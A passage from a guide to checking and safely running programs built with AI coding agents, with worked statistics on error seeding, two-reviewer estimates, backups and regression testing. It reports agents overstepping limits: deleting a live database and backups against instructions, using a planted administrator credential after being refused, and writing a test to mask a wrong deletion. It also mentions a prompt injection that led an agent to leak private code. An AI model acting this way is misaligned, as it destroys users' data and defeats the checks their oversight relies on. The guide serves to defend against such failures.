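The business users who judged AI-written sales analyses missed serious flaws despite warnings, a direct request to look for mistakes and a bonus. If overconfidence were the main obstacle, the warnings should have solved most of the problem, so Virk and Liu conclude that it can't explain the result. They think that people had trouble applying what they knew to unfamiliar technical material, and that some weren't interested enough to try.

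The survey also suggests that skill matters. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging the code. But which group someone belonged to no longer made a significant difference once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had built software this way and how many hours they spent each week on it and on programming without AI. People who programmed more without AI checked AI-written code more often. Fawzy and colleagues call the difference between knowing the risks and being able to act on them a "perception–action gap", but present it as a hypothesis because people were describing their own behaviour.

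Some habits were common to all three groups, so skill doesn't explain everything. Most people agreed that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes and usually run the code once to see if it works.

An earlier review, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), covered 101 blog posts, articles and other sources with first-hand evidence of how people build software with AI. It found 132 passages about checking. People skipped testing and review in 36% of them, tested or edited the code by hand in 29%, trusted the code without checking it in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%.

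These are shares of passages, not people. They make checking look rarer than it is, because the review looked for sources that described signs such as minimal or no testing and excluded experienced developers who checked their code carefully. The review is more informative about motives. Speed accounted for 62% of the passages about why people work this way, and 68% of the passages about quality described the code as fast but flawed. Many of these people seem to have known their code had problems and decided that checking it would take too long.

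Professionals put much more effort into checking. Panko cites a study of 84 software projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of all development resources, and every project team said this was too little. When Panko asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, they typically replied that this would be crazy. With an agent, the share of time spent on checking can seem even more unreasonable, because a program built in 20 minutes may take two hours to check. But the time the agent took doesn't determine how much checking the program needs.

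All three obstacles probably matter, at different points. Overconfidence can keep the translator from starting to check, as Thorne and Ball feared when they asked whether overconfident users would see any need to test. Lack of skill limits what the translator finds, and the translator usually stops because of the time and effort that checking takes. A warning helps only with overconfidence. To deal with the other two obstacles, the translator needs to know how good a check is and how much another one is likely to find.

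### Planting errors to measure a check

A check can find nothing because the program is good or because the check is bad. In *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, McConnell (1997) describes a colleague who added several hundred lines to a program and got no error messages on the first attempt. The new lines were in a section that was switched off, so the computer had never processed them.

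The translator can measure how well a check works by putting known errors into the program and counting how many the check finds. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who adapted it from methods for counting wild animals.

Suppose a second agent makes a copy of the invoicing program, puts ten faults into it and lists them in a file that the translator doesn't open yet. The translator checks the copy and finds six of the ten seeded faults, along with nine that were already in the program. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, those nine are also six-tenths of the total:

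estimated real faults = real faults found × (seeded faults ÷ seeded faults found) = 9 × 10/6 = 15.

So about six real faults remain.

McConnell recommends spreading the seeded errors over all of a program's functions and including both serious and trivial ones. He warns that people often forget to remove them, or introduce new errors while removing them. The translator avoids both problems by deleting the copy afterwards.

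Seeding takes even less work if the check is a set of automatic tests. The agent can make ten copies of the program with one fault in each, and the computer can run the translator's six fee tests on all of them. The tests would catch a rate of 0.21 or a missing surcharge, but not a reused invoice number or a wrong address, because they only cover fees. The translator can then see from the missed faults which parts of the program still need a test.

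Ten seeded faults give only a rough estimate. If a check finds six of the ten, its detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence, so the total number of real faults could be between 10 and 34 when the check has found nine. If the check finds 30 of 50 seeded faults instead, the range for the total narrows to between 12 and 20.

A simpler rule is to keep improving the check until it finds all ten faults, then test it on ten new ones that the translator hasn't seen. A check that finds fewer than 74% of such faults has less than a 5% chance of catching all ten. The new faults are essential because a test that the translator wrote to catch a particular fault will catch it.

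### Comparing two reviewers' lists

The translator can also estimate how many faults remain without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same program separately. Suppose one finds eight faults and the other six, with four in common. The second reviewer found four of the first one's eight, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If the six faults on the second list are half of the total, there are 12:

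estimated faults = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12.

Together the reviewers found ten different faults (8 + 6 − 4), so about two remain.

The method doesn't require equally good reviewers. In a blog post about it, Cook simulated a program with 100 bugs and two testers, one with a 30% chance of finding each bug and the other with a 40% chance. The estimates of the total were off by about 16 bugs on average. The two testers would find about 58 different bugs between them, so using that count as the estimate would be off by about 42.

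When the lists are short, one more or one fewer fault in common changes the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had three faults in common instead of four, the estimate would be 16 in all, with five left to find. If they had five in common, less than one would be left. With none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

A corrected version of the formula adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses this version to estimate how many prediction markets of a certain kind two searches had missed, and also gives a formula for the margin of error. For the two reviewers, the corrected estimate is 11.6 faults in total, with a 95% range of about 8 to 15. They have already found ten, so between zero and about five could remain.

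Both reviewers must examine the same version. Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* points out that if someone fixes the faults the first reviewer found before the second review, the second reviewer can't find them again. This reduces the overlap between the two lists and raises the estimate. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they usually appear on only one list. If two of the first reviewer's eight reported faults were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimate from 12 to 9. The translator should therefore confirm every reported fault before counting it, and have the agent repair the faults only after both reviews.

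The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things, so each reviewer has to cover the whole program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* compares the problem to fishing in different waters. If the translator tests only fees and an agent reads only the code that stores files, they will find few of the same faults, even if they find nearly every fault between them.

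Panko notes that none of the audits of working spreadsheets had several people inspect the same spreadsheet separately and report the errors each of them found. With such reports, researchers could have estimated how many errors the auditors had missed.

### Why the estimates run low

Both calculations assume that every fault is equally easy to find. But two reviewers tend to find the same easy faults. The large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything, while the hard faults are missing from both lists.

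Take the earlier example of two readers who each find 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones. With ten faults of each kind, the average numbers come out like this:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by each reviewer | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Found by at least one | 9.9 | 5.1 | 15 |

Five faults are left, almost all of them hard to find, but the estimate of 12 × 12 ÷ 9 = 16 faults in total suggests that only one is left.

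Seeding gives a low estimate for a slightly different reason. The estimate would be right on average if the seeded faults had the same mix of easy and hard ones as the real faults, but whoever plants them is likely to choose faults that are easy to think of, such as a wrong number or a missing line. Suppose a check finds 60% of the seeded faults but only 30% of the real ones. Based on the nine real faults it found, the estimated total would be 15, with six remaining, but the actual total would be 30, with 21 remaining.

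Planted errors can be hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 programs, each with one planted error, made from 17 programs written independently for the same task. The researchers measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors were as hard to find as the hardest real ones, but difficulty varied widely in both groups. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one.

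More reviewers would help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the calculation that allow for differences between faults, between testers or both. The versions that let faults differ in difficulty need more than two lists. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), even the usual methods need at least four inspectors to give suitable results. Four agents cost little, but if they all misread the request in the same way, the estimate will miss the resulting fault because none of them will have listed it.

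The translator should therefore treat these numbers as minimums. An estimate of six remaining faults is a good reason to keep checking, but zero means only that the reviewers have probably found most of the faults they can find.

### When another check is no longer worth it

A small program may have only one fault or none. The formulas are little use in that case, because they always give an estimate of zero when a check finds no real faults. It is more useful to ask how much a clean check lowers the chance that a fault remains.

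Suppose the invoicing program has a 50% chance of containing one fault, and a check finds 60% of faults. The check will find nothing if the program has no fault (50%) or if it has one and the check misses it (20%). So after a clean check, the chance of a fault is 20 out of 70, or 29%. The table gives the chance of a fault after further clean checks. The last column is based on the same mix of easy and hard faults as before.

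| Clean checks in a row | All faults equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% |

The translator can use these figures to apply the earlier rule that a check should cost less than the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose a fault would cost 300 before anyone noticed it, and each check takes an hour that the translator values at 40. The first check has a 30% chance of finding a fault, so it is worth 90 on average. That is more than 40, so the translator should do it.

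If that check finds nothing, any remaining fault is probably one that this kind of check tends to miss. Repeating it is therefore worth only about 32 when half of the possible faults are hard to find this way. A different kind of check that finds those faults as easily as the others is worth about 51. So after reading the program once without finding anything, the translator should run tests or have an agent rebuild it instead of reading it again.

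The 300 and the even chance are guesses, and the translator can change them. Even a third or fourth check would be worth an hour if a fault could cost 3,000, but the first wouldn't be if it could cost only 50. An average loss is the wrong measure for a fault that could delete client files, so the translator shouldn't stop just because the next check doesn't seem worth an hour.

It is best to decide when to stop before starting, because confidence tends to rise during checking. For the invoicing program, the translator might decide to stop when every worked case gives the expected fee, the tests catch all ten newly seeded faults, and a different kind of check finds no more faults. If that last check finds a fault, the translator has the agent repair it, runs all the tests again, and tries another kind of check before stopping.

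## Limiting and noticing errors in use

The translator has stopped checking the program and now uses it to send real invoices. The program may still contain a fault that every check missed. The translator can limit how much damage such a fault could do, and can compare the program's results with other records so that a failure doesn't go unnoticed for long.

### Lost and exposed data

A wrong fee usually costs a little money at a time, and a corrected invoice can fix it. Two cases from the spring of 2026 involved a different kind of harm.

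In April an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with a credential, meaning a password or token that gives access to an account. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found a token in an unrelated file, and sent one command. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups, which were on the same volume. The agent had instructions not to take destructive steps that nobody had requested.

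Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data from copies it kept elsewhere. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion they made on its website, and has since extended this to deletions that a program requests directly. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that more limited ones existed, but concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious.

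*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar deletions, one at a company using Replit's agent in July 2025 and one at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was restored from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

The other case involves exposed data. In May the security firm RedAccess reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items that people had built with four popular tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). RedAccess also found an app for planning a couple's holiday in Belgium that showed strangers their hotel and dinner reservations. Some of the tools made an app public unless its owner changed a setting.

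The size of the problem is uncertain. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* cites WIRED's report that the same research found more than 5,000 apps with practically no access controls, and that close to 2,000 of them seemed to expose private data. The companies behind the tools objected that some owners had made their apps public on purpose, and that RedAccess had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate. But Axios confirmed several of the exposures itself.

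Testing the results would not have prevented either kind of harm. The holiday planner may have listed every reservation correctly. The translator's program could pass all six fee tests and still leave the client list open to anyone with the address.

### Limits on access and action

The translator has to limit both the program and the agent. The program does the same few things every week. The translator uses the agent again whenever they want a change, and it can usually run any command they could.

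| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to client and job records | The program changes or deletes the records it works from | The translator adds new clients by hand |
| A credential for one folder or one function | A mistake reaches other files or accounts | A new feature may need a new credential |
| Drafts that the translator sends | A client receives a wrong invoice or another client's prices | About a minute of reading per invoice |
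| A cap on spending and on invoices per run | A program stuck in a loop runs up charges or produces hundreds of invoices | The program stops in a busy week until the translator raises the cap |
| A backup that neither the program nor the agent can reach | Deleted or overwritten files are lost for good | Storage, and about 15 minutes for each test of the backup |

Read-only access is the simplest of these when a program only has to look things up. ezyang recommends looking for ways to make faults harmless, and made the data-exploring tool read-only. Such a tool can't damage the data, though it can still show a wrong number.

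Narrow credentials are less convenient than broad ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private code. A credential that could only read the public project would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to repair that project's code, which requires permission to change it, and the task after that might involve another project. People therefore tend to grant broad access once and leave it in place.

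Narrow permissions also prevent less than they seem to. Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems. The recommended restrictions generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables. But on four of the eight systems that had such restrictions, the loss of original records hardly changed, partly because agents could still delete records individually. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted access, an agent used an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted in the data, mostly after the system had refused one of its requests. So the translator should also keep other passwords out of any folder the agent can read.

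Approval works only if people read what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, notes that frequent permission requests lead many users to approve everything blindly or turn the requests off. A translator with a handful of invoices a week can read each draft, but probably won't keep reading them if the program also asks before opening every file.

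Reviewing changes in one batch is less tiring than approving them one at a time. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The translator can get much of this benefit by having the agent work on a copy of the program with invented clients and replacing the real version only after the tests pass.

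Watching the agent is not enough, because it can do damage faster than a person can react. According to the headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Backups that work

In 40% of the cases with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user could not fully recover. People are more likely to report bad losses in public, so the share among all accidents is probably lower.

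Ordinary backups are very effective against deletion. Kaya and colleagues ran 22 scripted mistakes on four common database systems, omitting those that did not apply to a given system. They then recovered every lost record they were tracking by restoring the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend.

Where a backup is stored matters as much as whether it exists. Agents lost protected records in 392 trials that had no special restrictions or backups, and in 215 of those they destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original. Many of those agents had been asked to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. An agent could delete a folder called "invoices_old" in the same way.

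To test a backup, the translator restores it to an empty folder, opens the latest invoice, and compares the number of invoices and their total with the current records. This reveals a backup that stopped running months ago or leaves out the client list.

The translator needs backup versions that go back further than the time between two reviews of the records, because damage can go unnoticed for a while. In 10% of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues knew what the user had noticed, the user discovered the harm only later, and in another 8% the user still hadn't discovered it. If the program damages a file and the translator notices after three weeks, last night's backup contains the damaged file. Backups don't help with a leak, because restoring files doesn't undo the disclosure of a password or a price list.

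### Making silent failures visible

Agents often write programs that hide errors, like the journal application that DAPLab tested. The translator should therefore ask the agent to make each run end with a count, such as "6 jobs, 5 invoices, 1 stopped because the word count is missing". If the numbers don't add up, the program has skipped a job.

Range checks catch inputs that are unlikely to be right. If the translator's jobs never exceed 5,000 words, the program can stop when somebody enters 10,000 instead of 1,000, which would produce a bill for 1,200 instead of 120. It should ask for confirmation rather than correct the number itself, since a client may send a long job. A range check can't find a typing error that gives a plausible number, or a fault in how the program prices a valid one. For example, a 200-word rush job passes any sensible range check, and the faulty program still prices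 it at 40.

Comparing the program's totals with an outside record can reveal other failures, but the translator has to choose the right record.

| Job | Price on the client's order | Program's invoice | Payment on the bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1,000 words, rush | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 200 words, rush | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 310 | 310 |

If the program charges too little, the bank statement still matches the invoices, because the client pays the amount invoiced. Only the client's orders show this error. The bank statement would reveal an invoice that never arrived, a double payment or a payment for an invoice the program had deleted. If clients don't state a price in their orders, the translator can at least compare the list of jobs with the invoices to find jobs that nobody billed.

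Matching each line is safer than comparing totals, since an invoice that is 10 too high can cancel out one that is 10 too low. Checking monthly also limits the loss. The missing rush surcharge in the earlier example cost the translator 60 a month, so the translator would lose about 60 before noticing it, rather than 720 over a year.

### Running the program beside the old method

For the first few weeks, the translator can keep pricing every job the old way and compare that fee with the program's. As with the tests, it is best to work out the fee before looking at the program's result.

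Suppose the translator now has six jobs a week, which makes 48 invoices in eight weeks. A fault that affects one job in 20 has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.95^48) of appearing at least once in that time. The chance falls to about 38% for a fault that affects one job in 100, and to about 9% for one in 500. To have a 91% chance of seeing the one-in-500 fault, the translator would need about 1,230 invoices, or almost four years of double work.

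Eight weeks is therefore long enough to expose most faults that occur often, but not rare ones. By the rule for clean runs, 48 matching fees show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%. They are still much better evidence than 48 invoices that caused no complaints, because the comparison exposes every wrong fee unless the old method gives the same wrong answer.

At five minutes per invoice, the eight weeks of checks take four hours. Afterwards, the translator can check one randomly chosen invoice a week. Over a year, that gives about a 93% chance of picking at least one invoice affected by a fault that occurs in 5% of them.

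Checking jobs at random is a poor way to find faults in rare kinds of job. A fault that affects one job in 500 overall may affect every job of one kind, such as those for clients abroad. The translator should also price the first job of any new kind by hand, even years later, because the eight weeks may not include a short rush job, a refund or the end of a tax year.

### When an edit breaks something that worked

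The old comparisons become less useful when the agent changes the program. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often later changes do damage. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 software projects. Each request started a new conversation, and the agents were not told whether their earlier work was right. A translator who asks for a small change every three months would take five years to make 20 requests, and would probably start a new conversation each time.

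In 23% to 43% of the attempts at a series, depending on the agent, a later request broke a test that had passed earlier. Only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again, so the agents seldom repaired a fault by chance. Requests that started from a broken program failed about twice as often as others, partly because they were harder.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, that 11.4% of requirements that had worked failed at a later check. In *TensorBench* (2026), between 16.1% and 36.7% of agents' changes broke at least one existing test. The newest Claude model did better than its predecessor, but one version of Codex did worse than the version before it, so a newer agent isn't always less likely to break existing code. All these projects are probably more complicated than an invoicing program. A change to a small program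 is less likely to break something, but if it does, the translator has nobody else to notice.

The remedy is to rerun all the saved tests after every change, before asking for the next one. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. In the study, agents attempted the same task twice, once starting from code by human developers and once from the agent's own earlier work. Two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from this failing code ended with every test passing. When the agent's earlier work passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already completed the next task, the agents did no worse than with the developers' code.

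The agent's new tests can't replace the old ones. In *RepoClean* (2026), an agent removing obsolete code deleted a part the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the part was gone. The new test passed, but an older one failed. According to Saffron, agents' code became much more robust once they could run all the tests with a short command. The translator can ask for such a command and use it too.

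If a test fails, the translator should tell the agent which one. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repaired 28–60% of newly broken tests after a single message saying only that the work had failed, up from 8–30% without it. For the two models they tested this way, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of that bare message. After the repair, the translator should rerun every test, not just the one that failed. In the trial by Feng and colleagues, only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two corrections. After two unsuccessful attempts, it is often better to return to the last version that passed and reword the request.

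### Changes outside the program

A program can also become wrong without any edit if the rules it follows change. Rerunning saved tests detects only changes in the program. Suppose it adds sales tax at 20%, and the government raises the rate to 21%. The tests still check for 20%, so they all pass while every new invoice is wrong.

The translator can list every outside fact and service that the program depends on, such as the tax rate, the source of exchange rates and the email provider, with the date each was last checked. A range check also helps. If an exchange rate differs by more than 10% from the previous week's, the program should stop, because the service may have changed the form of its figures.

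Two years later, the translator may also have forgotten why a 200-word rush job costs 50, and may agree when an agent offers to "correct" the price to 40. A short reason beside each rule in the written statement makes that mistake less likely.

### When a private program gets other users

Few spreadsheets created at work are used only by their creator. In *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (2008), only 13.5% of respondents said that nobody else used the spreadsheets they created, while about half said that two to five other people did. 15.7% said that their spreadsheets often became permanent assets of the organisation.

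Estimates of how long spreadsheets last vary widely. In *Breviz*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2011) report an average life of more than five years and an average of 13 users per spreadsheet, from a study at the Dutch investment bank Robeco. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019) found much shorter lives at a university, where finance staff said that 29% of their major spreadsheets lasted more than two years and registry staff said 9%. How long a spreadsheet lasts probably depends more on the kind of work it is used for than on the software.

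Early figures suggest that many agent-built tools also stay in use and reach other people. *34% of people shipping software using AI tools* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a survey of 818 American workers for Zapier, which sells software for connecting such tools. Among those without a programming background, 54% said most or all of their tools were still in use, and 56% had made something that customers or the public would see. Everyone surveyed had built a tool for work, so the results can't show how often a household program gains a second user.

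New users may misunderstand a program that works correctly. *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025) cites research in which two of the five most frequently reported spreadsheet errors involved people who missed mistakes or misread the results of a spreadsheet they had inherited. A colleague who takes over the invoicing program may not know that its fees exclude tax.

Suppose the colleague charges 0.10 per word and has clients who pay in dollars. The translator's clean record is little evidence that the program will handle these jobs correctly, so the colleague needs new worked cases and a new period of running the program alongside the old method. If both people use the program on their own computers, the two copies may issue the same invoice number, which couldn't happen with one user. If they put it on a shared website instead, they need to check who can open it, starting by trying it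 in a browser that isn't logged in.
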